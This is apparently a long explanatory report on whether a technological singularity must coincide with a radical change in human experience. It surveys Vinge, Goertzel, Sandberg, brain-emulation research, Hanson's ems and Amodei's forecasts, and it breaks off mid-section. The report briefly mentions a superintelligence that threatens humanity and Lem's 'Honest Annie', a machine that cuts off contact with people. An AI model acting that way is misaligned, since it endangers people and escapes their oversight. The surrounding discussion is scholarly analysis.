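# Whether a technological singularity must coincide with a subjective singularity in human experience

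## What a technological and a subjective singularity are

Writers on the future of technology use the word "singularity" for two different events. One is the creation of non-human intelligence far superior to human intelligence, usually called the technological singularity. The other is a radical change in human experience, which people would bring about by altering living brains or uploading minds from brains to computers. In 2003, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called a change of this kind a "subjective singularity." Popular accounts tend to conflate the two and give a single date for the arrival of superhuman machines and the end of human life as people have known it. The coincidence claim is the view that the two must arrive together, or nearly so.

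The claim has no founding text. Its parts appear in memoirs, essays, interviews and mailing-list posts from 1958 onwards, mostly in passing, and often under a word the writer also used for something else.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The modern use of "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, which Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann* after his friend's death. They discussed how the accelerating progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life" seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

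Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in the passage. He mentions both technology and the way people live without saying which drives the other, and a "mode of life" could mean work and habits or something deeper. Just before the passage, he records von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science because "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". That comes closer to experience, though people can lose interest in mathematics without any change to their brains.

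In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would not need to invent anything further, provided the first ultraintelligent machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

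This argument requires human minds to fall behind machines, but not to change. Good thought the designers would first have to learn more about the human brain, human thought, or both, but saw that knowledge as a means of building the machine. The same paper also suggests an interim symbiosis between people and machines, such as joint chess-playing teams.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity by its cause, the creation through technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and listed four ways it might happen. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Links between computers and their users might become so close that the users would count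 as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the route through awakened computers leaves people out altogether. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it was probably an easier route than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. But while von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind, Vinge held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

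Vinge turned to experience towards the end of the essay. He wrote that strongly superhuman entities, whose minds would differ from ours in more than speed, would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He called these essential features of the Singularity, so he was using the word for both the arrival of a superior intellect and a new way of being a subject. But the features belong to the superhuman entities. If those entities are all machines, we can't conclude anything from these features about what it is like to be a person. Even in his most optimistic scenario, Vinge allowed for "stay-behinds", people who remain unaltered while others change.

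### How later writers divided the meanings

Within a few years, several people tried to clear up the ambiguity. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas: accelerating change, a prediction horizon beyond which nobody can foresee events, and an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, credits Bostrom with this grouping in a longer list. All three ideas concern the pace of technology, the power of minds or the limits of forecasting, rather than what a person feels.

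Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits), gives three definitions of the singularity in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One is again the prediction horizon. Another is the "AI-Singularity", in which superintelligent machines come immediately after human-level ones and leave people behind in a runaway acceleration; in happier versions, the machines "uplift" people to their own level by uploading them. The third, which More himself expected, is a "Surge", a historically brief passage from the human condition to a posthuman one, with agelessness, superintelligence and "physical, intellectual, and emotional self-sculpting".

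Emotional self-sculpting is clearly a change in experience, and More made it part of what the word means. He also allowed the changes that make someone posthuman to arrive separately. In the Surge, people may become posthuman in stages, and some may be further along than others. He thought it fairly likely, for instance, that very long life would come before superintelligence. The AI-Singularity either leaves human experience alone or changes it through a further act by the machines. More's definitions therefore include both a singularity that transforms experience and one that does not.

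The fullest list is Sandberg's. In 2010 Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change, with technology growing exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools
- an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
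- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, for example when posthumans or artificial intelligences succeed humanity
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection pays better and better until it produces a crisis
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which hardly anyone thinks plausible

Of these, only the phase transition directly concerns human experience, and only if the successors are transformed people rather than artificial intelligences. The prediction horizon concerns people's ability to foresee the future, which they may lose while feeling much as they always did.

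Sandberg warned that writers conflate "different elements that likely (but not necessarily) occur in parallel". This warning applies to the claim that the two singularities must coincide, as one of his models illustrates. The model, which formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds human intelligence constant at X while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below X, following Y(t) = a + bt. Machines match human intelligence at t = (X − a)/b and then surpass it. Sandberg counts this overtaking as a singular event of the superintelligence and phase-transition kinds, although nothing in the model accelerates and the model assumes that human minds do not change. The model is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows that a technological singularity makes sense even if human experience stays fixed.

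In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) found that every careful account of the singularity involved acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but that the accounts described two different scenarios. In one, artificial superintelligence emerges and may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves, and their descendants escape disease, ageing and hunger. Eden thought that mixing the two had caused persistent confusion and helped to discredit the whole debate.

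Eden's human scenario differs from the subjective singularity because Eden sorts scenarios by who becomes superintelligent. Escaping disease and hunger changes a person's health and fortune, and a far better memory need not alter what joy or fear feels like. Someone could also gain a wholly new emotional life without becoming more intelligent. Intelligence and experience may well change together when people alter their brains, but that needs an argument.

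### What counts as a change in experience

"Subjective singularity" is not a standard term. Goertzel used it in two senses in a post on the web forum BrainMeta.com on 4 March 2003. The first is a drastic alteration of human experience through virtual reality, genetic engineering, neuromodification or uploading. The second is the creation of non-human intelligences so much smarter than people that most of their activities are as opaque to us as ours are to a dog. Anthony Judge quotes the post in *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (2009), a survey of ten varieties of singularity.

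Most people use "technological singularity" in the sense that concerns non-human intelligences, as this report does. "Subjective singularity" here means only the alteration of human experience. In the same post, Goertzel adds that either kind of subjective singularity could in principle occur without a "tech Singularity", but that the two are likely to come together. This is probably not a verdict on the coincidence claim, because Goertzel tied the technological side to speed. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) describes it as technology advancing so fast that humans cannot keep up, and pairs this with a psychological aspect, "a radical transition in the nature of experience". His remark therefore links transformed experience to very rapid technological progress, and only indirectly to superior machines.

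Much of what people hope or fear from such machines would change their circumstances but not how their minds work. A translator who loses her work to a machine, or a widower who talks to one every evening, has experiences that nobody had in 1950, but each still has an ordinary human brain, in which boredom, pride and grief work as they did before. If such changes counted as a subjective singularity, the coincidence claim would be true but uninteresting, because machines far superior to people could hardly take a large part in the world without changing some people's daily lives.

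The distinction is not perfectly clean. Goertzel's list includes virtual reality, but a headset changes what reaches the brain without changing how the brain works. His precedents for a transformation of experience were the emergence of civilisation, language and rational thought, none of which was brought about with drugs or electrodes. Learning to read also changes a brain, since the brain can then do something it could not do before. A subjective singularity therefore has to be defined by the means that produce it. These are uploading and neuromodification, which is the use of drugs, stimulation, implants or genes to make a living brain feel or think differently. This definition excludes purely cultural transformations, however deep.

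Some related terms are excluded for the same reason. Judge quotes the writer Peter Russell, who in 1998 predicted a "spiritual singularity", a burst of rapid inner awakening that might arrive before any technological singularity. Russell's prediction concerns both experience and timing, but the change comes about through inner development. Judge's own "cognitive singularity" is the point at which the relevant information exceeds what any group of people with unaltered minds can process.

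Goertzel's standard for a subjective singularity, given in the forum post, was "a replacement of human mind with something different", and the comparison with the rise of language implies a similar standard. A pill that lifts someone's mood for an evening falls far short of it, while the merging and copying of selves that Vinge described clearly meets it. A lasting power to choose one's own emotions and a life of several thousand years are harder cases. A longer life is at first only a change of circumstance, but it could later force a change in the mind itself. Vinge observed that a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, so an immortal would have to grow, and might eventually have little fellow-feeling with the person it once was.

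Goertzel's definition of a subjective singularity requires a highly significant change in "a moderately large percentage of humans" but gives no figure. It is unclear whether one per cent of humanity, about eighty million people, would be enough. The definition still needs some such threshold, because without one, a single person radically changed by an implant would count as a subjective singularity.

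The requirement creates an asymmetry between the two singularities. A single machine could be a far superior intelligence, and Sandberg allows for this when he notes that a singularity may be local, meaning the takeoff of a single entity or small group, or global. A subjective singularity requires clinics to treat, or engineers to scan, large numbers of people, who must agree or submit to it. The technological singularity could therefore happen on a particular date, while the subjective one would more likely happen gradually over a long period. The lag between them, meaning the calendar time from one arrival to the other, depends partly on which point in that period counts as the arrival of the subjective singularity.

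### Three readings of "must"

People who say that the two singularities must coincide may mean that they coincide by definition. Goertzel came close to this when he reserved "The Singularity", with capitals, for the combination of runaway technology and transformed experience. Neither alone would then be the Singularity, but this definition doesn't settle whether one could occur without the other. According to the more recent description of *The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024), readers will need to understand that "the Technological Singularity is an Experiential Singularity as well". This claim is harder to classify, because "is" could state a definition, a consequence or a forecast.

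Goertzel himself had argued well against settling such matters by definition. On a mailing list in 2001, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as the moment any greater-than-human intelligence exists. Goertzel (2001), in *FW: Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald*, replied with two cases. A machine might become superintelligent and have no far-reaching effect on humanity, like "Honest Annie" in a story by Stanislaw Lem, which stops communicating with people once it reaches that level. Or people might master molecular engineering, and with it bliss on command, yet find that physical law allows no intelligence much greater than their own. Goertzel thought such a physical limit immensely unlikely, and agreed that superhuman intelligence was both the likeliest path to a Singularity and very likely to lead to one, but a very likely connection does not make the two the same by definition. Under the definitions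 given above, the argument from definition could still apply only when a transformed person is also the superior intelligence, and then much depends on whether that person still counts as human.

Others mean that one event would cause the other. Goertzel wrote in a 2004 essay that the technological Singularity "can be expected to induce" rapid and dramatic change in life, mind and experience. Causation could also run the other way, if people with altered brains became able to build machines that nobody can build now. A causal claim needs a mechanism and reasons to think that nothing would interrupt it. It also leaves the timing open. If superior machines led to transformed minds only after two hundred years, the causal claim would be true, but a forecast that both would arrive together would be badly wrong.

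On the remaining reading, the two singularities will in practice arrive within a few years of each other, whatever is possible in principle. Neither has to cause the other, since both might grow out of the same advances in computing and brain science. But people and institutions would have to move quickly, and More gave a reason to doubt that they would. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when firms reorganised to make use of them. He wrote that practice tends to lag behind technology and that projections rarely allow for this. A superintelligence might shorten such delays, and More's example concerns ordinary firms with ordinary managers, so it doesn't show that long delays would happen again.

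The four possible combinations, with a scenario for each, look like this:

| | Human experience changes radically | Human experience stays much as it was |
|---|---|---|
| **Far superior non-human intelligence exists** | Superintelligent machines raise people to their own level by uploading them (the happier AI-Singularity in More and Kurzweil) | A machine becomes superintelligent and breaks off contact with people (Lem's "Honest Annie", cited by Goertzel) |
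| **No such intelligence exists** | Molecular engineering gives people bliss on command, but physical law rules out minds much greater than ours (Goertzel) | Computers grow very powerful, but nobody learns to organise them into a superhuman mind, and progress levels off (Vinge) |

All four cells can be described without contradiction, so the meanings of the words alone do not guarantee that the two singularities coincide. This does little to refute the causal and practical claims, because each cell describes the world at one date, and the world can later change from one cell to another. Honest Annie's silence might last only a week. People might also alter their own brains a century after the machine fell silent, without its help. Both singularities would then have happened, but neither would have caused the other.

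## When uploaded or enhanced people are themselves the superior intelligence

The claim that the two singularities must coincide is strongest when the superior intelligence is a former human being. Suppose engineers upload a physicist and then improve the upload until no unaltered colleague can follow its work. The project would produce a far superior intellect and radically alter a human life at the same time. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, closer links with computers and better biology, also involve enhancing people.

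The argument needs four premises:

1. Engineers will learn to copy a human mind into a computer, or join one to a computer, and it will go on thinking.
2. They, or the mind itself, will be able to improve the result until it far surpasses every unaltered person.
3. Nobody will build a far superior machine by some other method first.
4. The improvements will change what experience is like, and will do so for a large number of people.

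### How researchers try to copy a brain

The best-developed proposal for copying a mind is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) distinguishes emulation from simulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom did in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation also reproduces the processes inside the original that cause those outputs, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

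Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it will probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or find that there was none, so the language model is not an upload.

Researchers start by recording the animal's neurons while it is alive, using either proteins that glow when a cell is active or inserted electrodes. The proteins cover many cells but usually respond too slowly to show each electrical pulse, or spike. Electrodes detect every spike, but from a few thousand cells at most. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to see how this affects the others. They use the recordings to set the parameters of the later model and to check its predictions.

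The next step, mapping the brain's structure, happens after death. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. But electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another.

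Modellers then turn the map into equations. Many use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage rises with each input, leaks away over time and produces a spike when it reaches a threshold. In outline, the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows

τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

where τ sets how fast the voltage leaks, V₀ is the resting voltage, sⱼ(t) is the signal from neuron j, and Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i. The connectome supplies A. It does not supply w, the strength of a synapse, which in a real brain varies from one connection to the next.

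Finally, the model needs a real or virtual body and a world to act in. The body's senses provide the model's input, and its muscles respond to the model's output. Researchers then compare the resulting behaviour with the animal's.

Mapping a person's brain this way would destroy it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this kind of procedure destructive uploading and notes that many people expect it to become feasible before the alternatives. One alternative is gradual uploading, in which tiny devices would each learn to do the work of a single neuron and then replace it, until no biological neurons were left. Another is nondestructive uploading, which would ideally use a scanner that could record every synapse without opening the skull, but Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon.

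### What researchers have achieved, from worms to humans

Zanichelli and colleagues cover five organisms. The table gives the position they described in September 2025.

| Organism | Neurons | Largest recordings | Wiring map | Models | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons at once | About ten, from different worms | 136 model neurons steer a virtual worm along a zigzag path | Chemical signalling; electrical properties of most cells |
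| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Images of the whole brain, with proofreading unfinished | Single circuits; a virtual fish that holds its place in a current | A finished map; fast recording |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Most of the brain, but without clear single cells throughout | Complete for the female brain and the male nervous system | A whole-brain model of feeding and grooming | Synapse strengths; learning; hormones |
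| Mouse | About 70 million | About a million, near the surface | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex | A whole map; recordings from deep regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 from one probe during surgery | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Networks of human size with inferred wiring | Almost all the necessary data |

The first map of the worm's wiring, or connectome, appeared in 1986, but four decades later nobody has a model that does everything a worm does. This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapses. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often did not follow the routes the wiring predicted. Individual worms also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. Another group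 used recordings from 284 worms to forecast neural activity for up to about twenty seconds, and calculated that two-minute forecasts would require about 8,400 worms. A human brain has nearly 290 million times as many neurons as a worm.

Research on the fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled about 127,400 fly neurons, gave them all identical properties, and fitted only one parameter, the overall strength of the synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming that they could check by experiment, 91 per cent were correct. Wiring therefore determines a good deal of what a fly does. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, and the model has no spontaneous activity and cannot learn.

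Most of the news in 2026 has also been about flies. In March the startup Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had joined a complete emulation to a body. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. These readings steer controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect movement. Signals from the virtual eyes reach the brain model but hardly affect the fly's behavior, and hunger and learning are largely missing.

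An experiment published in August shows why lifelike movement proves little. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how a team at the University of Washington linked a worm's connectome to a fly's virtual body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the hybrid walked like a real fly. A worm has no legs, so the skill must have come from the translating network, not the worm's wiring.

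Human uploads would raise the same problem. Chalmers expects most people to accept partial uploading once they see friends and relatives behaving normally after it. But if a flexible trained network converts the copied brain's activity into speech, normal behaviour is weak evidence that the copy is faithful.

In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Hobbyists soon posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one piece of music, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Such a map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical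 properties of the cells.

A Chinese news article, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), describes a more careful model of the link between brain and body, presented at a neuroscience conference in November. Its makers connected each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies, and activating those neurons made it turn. These results are better evidence than lifelike walking because they concern the model's internal activity as well as its movement.

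The body may matter for another reason. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* covers another fly connectome, which *Nature* published in June. It suggests that local circuits throughout the nervous system share control of behaviour, rather than the brain directing everything. If people are at all similar, an upload of the brain alone would leave out part of what makes them act as they do.

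Recording remains the harder problem. Zebrafish are transparent enough for whole-brain imaging only for their first week or two, when they have little memory or individuality to study. Researchers can avoid this limit by studying *Danionella*, a tiny fish that never grows bone over its brain. They can image single cells across its adult brain without surgery (Bahramani, 2026, *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe*).

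Nothing comparable is in prospect for people. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. A human emulation would therefore depend on predicting what each neuron does from its structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do. Researchers hope to learn how from small animals. Even mapping one human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds, and the images would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

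Brain models with as many neurons as a human brain exist, but they are not copies of any person's brain. One team ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. The human neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion synapses. The team inferred the model's connections from brain scans divided into three-millimetre cubes, each containing a very large number of cells. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

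None of this suggests that human emulation is impossible. But nobody has yet faithfully emulated even the worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

### How a copy could surpass its original

An exact emulation of a person would be no cleverer than that person. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) nevertheless think emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence. They expect an emulation to have infallible memory from the start, to process in a fraction of a second what takes people hours, and to have access to the internet.

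But the same paper assumes that the emulation will be indistinguishable from the original brain, in which case it would forget things just as the original did. Perfect recall would need a further alteration, and high speed would need better hardware. To do an hour's thinking in one second, an emulation would have to run 3,600 times faster than a brain. The human-sized model described above used very simple neurons and still ran at least 65 times slower than a brain, so it would have to run about 234,000 times faster than it did. Faster processors alone may not be enough. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main limits on models of mammalian brains are now memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data.

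Still, an emulation would have advantages that no biological person has. The simplest is copying, which requires no understanding of how the mind works. A company that had emulated one excellent engineer could run a thousand copies of her for the price of the hardware, and would have to train her only once. The copies could do far more work than she could, but they would share her blind spots. If she wrongly dismissed a promising design, so would they, at least until their experiences had made them different.

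Editing could improve the quality of thought more directly. Engineers might, for example, enlarge an emulation's short-term memory or add neurons to a region it relied on. Unlike brain surgeons, they could save a copy before each change and restore it if the change did harm, although each failed version might itself be a person who suffered. There is a small precedent in the fly model, where Shiu's team switched off neurons, predicted the effect and tested the prediction by silencing the same neurons in real flies. But predicting the loss of a reflex is much easier than finding a change that makes somebody better at physics. Engineers could also have a working emulation and still not know what to change, because quite different settings can produce similar activity in a model.

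Running a mind faster may not make it think better. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it would not, because more time would not give the dog the abilities it lacks. A human mind would gain more from the extra speed, since an able person can solve many problems given enough years. But a fast emulation working on a new drug would still have to wait for cells to grow.

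Speed could matter indirectly if fast copies of good neuroscientists spent their time looking for useful edits. That would be Good's intelligence explosion with uploads as the designers. It makes the second premise plausible but not inevitable, because the loop depends on the searchers improving at least as fast as the edits get harder to find.

### Whom to upload first

If the first upload might become superintelligent, it matters a great deal who it is. Feygin and colleagues compare the choice to deciding what sort of god people would like to have. They want a volunteer aged between 21 and 65 who is a competent researcher, dislikes conflict and has long been satisfied with life. The candidate should also care about others' welfare and have little interest in power or tradition.

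The procedure borrows from earlier programmes that selected people for something new. Candidates would train for a long time, as NASA's early astronauts did, partly to give those with doubts time to withdraw. The organisers would exclude their own staff, who might feel pressed to volunteer, as the Human Genome Project did, and Feygin and colleagues would exclude relatives too. They advise against a popular election. Some of the risks have no good remedy. For instance, the first upload could not stay anonymous the way a genome project donor could, and a person who regretted the decision might find that ethical rules forbade switching the emulation off.

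Careful selection determines only what an emulation is like at the start. Feygin and colleagues themselves expect it to change with experience, and the edits that made it superintelligent might alter the values for which the committee chose it.

The plan also shows that a technological singularity could happen without a subjective one, even if the superior intelligence began as a person. With one volunteer and a successful series of improvements, a far superior intelligence would exist, while some eight billion people kept their existing brains.

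### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil's future avoids this difficulty by including nearly everybody. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would communicate with neurons and link them to computers outside the body. People would gradually do more of their thinking in the artificial part of their minds, which would keep improving while the biological part stayed much the same. By the 2040s, the artificial part would do almost all of it. Kurzweil rejects the idea that machines will overtake humanity because he expects the superior intelligence to be people who have merged with their machines. He dated the singularity to 2045 and kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

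If he is right, the two singularities arrive together because they are the same process. But today's implants are very far from such a link. The Neuralink implant that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 1,024 electrodes, one for every 84 million neurons in the brain, and the three participants used it to control computers.

Another problem is that the technology that makes merging powerful would probably produce a superior machine before most people had merged with anything. If the artificial part of a merged mind can eventually do nearly all the thinking, it is hard to see why it would need the biological part. Somebody could run similar hardware and software with no person attached, avoiding the surgery, the safety trials and the years of waiting for patients to consent. Chalmers similarly concludes that people would probably have to give up their biological core to match the speed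 and capacity of nonbiological systems.

### Hanson's economy of emulated workers

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed account of what might happen if engineers learned to emulate brains before anyone built human-level AI by other means. Hanson assumes that engineers understand the emulations, or "ems", too poorly to change more than a few simple things about them, so the improvement comes from copying ems and running them faster.

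Since employers can copy any worker, competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running the hardware. Employers mostly want copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, works most of the time and spends its leisure in virtual reality. It may copy itself for an afternoon's task, and the copy then ends or retires to a slower speed. The economy doubles every month or so.

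Biological people can't compete for jobs in this economy. Hanson expects them to live away from the crowded em cities, and those who own shares, property or pensions could become very rich as the economy grows. Their circumstances would change enormously, but they would still have ordinary human brains. The era might last only a year or two of calendar time, so a retiree could live through all of it.

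Whether this is a subjective singularity depends on how one counts people. Suppose a thousand people each had ten million copies. The ten billion ems would outnumber the eight billion biological humans and make up more than half of all minds of human origin, yet engineers would have uploaded only one living person in eight million. Goertzel's phrase "a moderately large percentage of humans" would cover this case if it refers to minds, but not if it refers to the people alive beforehand. A forecast should give both percentages.

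Hanson's scenario also separates intelligence from experience. Ems would be collectively far more capable than the rest of humanity, but because their makers can alter so little, an em would still feel boredom, ambition and affection much as its original did. Copying would be the strange part of its life, since a worker could know that she will end this evening while another version of her carries on, and no human has ever been in that position. It is debatable whether that changes what her experience is like or only what it is about.

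### Whether the person survives the change

Chalmers argues that systems with the same causal organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. If he is right, an exact emulation would feel the same as the brain it came from, so uploading alone would not change how life feels. If he is wrong and uploads feel nothing, uploading would not create a new kind of experience either. A subjective singularity would therefore have to come from what people did after uploading, such as editing their emotions or merging with their copies.

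A subjective singularity in human experience has to happen to someone who was human before. Chalmers imagines that engineers upload a man called Dave without destroying his brain, leaving both the biological BioDave and the uploaded DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is the original, so if DigiDave then becomes superintelligent, Dave's own experience does not change. If the procedure instead destroys the brain, then on the pessimistic view DigiDave is no more Dave than in the first case, so Dave has died and engineers have built a new mind on his pattern.

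Philosophers disagree about whether Dave would survive uploading because they disagree about what survival requires. Those who think it requires a living brain or organism will tend to be pessimists, while those who think it requires continuity of memory and mental life will tend to be optimists, provided that uploads are conscious. On a third view, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so Dave would survive as DigiDave only if BioDave did not exist. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. Survival is easier to believe in if the replacement is gradual, because Dave never seems to stop existing at any single moment.

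A technological singularity, by definition, requires a non-human intelligence, so a superintelligent upload would qualify only if it no longer counted as human. Whether the technological singularity coincided with a subjective one would then depend on whether the upload was still the same individual who had once been human. On the pessimistic view, destructive uploading could never produce an upload that was.

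### Machines that copy no brain

The weakest premise is that nobody will build a superior machine by another method first. The most capable AI systems of 2026 learned from text, images, code and feedback on their answers, without anyone scanning a brain. Their developers can sell each improvement as soon as it works. Comparatively few people work on brain emulation, and a partial emulation of a mouse brain would be of little use to customers.

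Emulation research could also help develop AI that competes with uploaded or enhanced people. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope it will lead to AI systems whose architecture resembles the brain's. An engineer who learned from it how the cortex stores memories could use the same principle in a machine without copying anybody's memories. The resulting intelligence would be based partly on neuroscience, but it would not be an uploaded or enhanced person. Emulation research already relies on AI to trace neurons in the brain maps it requires.

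A defender of coincidence can reply that people would still merge with the machines. Those who saw machines pull ahead would have a motive to join them, and Chalmers's remark about giving up the biological core describes that situation. The machines could also do much of the science, for instance by working out how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes that the superior intelligence would come before the altered people.

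The length of the delay would depend partly on work that intelligence alone cannot finish. A superior machine might correct a brain map in an afternoon, but it would still need microscopes to image brain slices, animals or volunteers for experiments, and people willing to undergo the procedure.

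## When machine intelligence comes first and is used to change human minds

A superior machine that is not derived from any human brain could still transform human experience through its research. It might design drugs, implants or scanners that no neuroscientist can design today, and people could use them to alter or upload themselves. The technological singularity would then soon cause the subjective one, because the machine works fast.

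It is easier to accept that machine intelligence could lead to changes in human minds than that it would do so quickly. Before a machine's idea can alter anyone's mind, somebody has to test it on brains, turn it into a drug or device, try it on volunteers and win approval for it, and people have to want it. More intelligence would shorten some of these steps a great deal and others hardly at all.

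### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known estimate of the overall speed-up comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It considers what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can direct laboratory equipment and people through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times faster than a person. One copy might be only somewhat cleverer than the best scientists, but together the copies would outdo any human institution.

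Amodei thinks a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing, and the use of light to make neurons fire. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries more than a shortage of laboratories does. The same few people often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets and years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and he expects the same of neuroscience.

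This argument relies partly on hindsight. Because CRISPR worked, it now looks like an idea that only needed a clever reader to notice it. Biologists have had many other ideas that looked just as good on paper, and often only a slow experiment could show which were wrong. Still, if ingenuity matters even half as much as Amodei thinks, much more of it would speed up biology considerably.

Amodei forecasts cures for most mental illness, then progress on ordinary troubles such as anxiety, irritability and poor concentration. Beyond that, he writes that "human baseline experience can be much better". Many people have had moments of revelation, love, beauty or meditative peace, and drugs can sometimes trigger them. He infers that such moments could fill more of people's lives. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects technical and social obstacles to keep it outside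 the five-to-ten-year period even with powerful AI.

Whether this amounts to a subjective singularity, which by Goertzel's standard replaces the human mind with something different, is debatable. A woman who felt awe every week instead of once in ten years would be better off, but people already feel awe. The change would come closer to meeting the standard if most people felt awe for most of their waking hours. The clearest cases of a subjective singularity, such as merging with one's own copies, require uploading. Amodei's essay therefore supports a lag of under ten years only if greatly improving familiar kinds of experience counts as a subjective singularity.

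### From ideas to experiments

AI already speeds up the search for ideas. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes two systems, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. In hours, they did work on literature, hypotheses and data that usually takes a team weeks or months. Robin found a possible treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, one of the main reasons people lose their sight.

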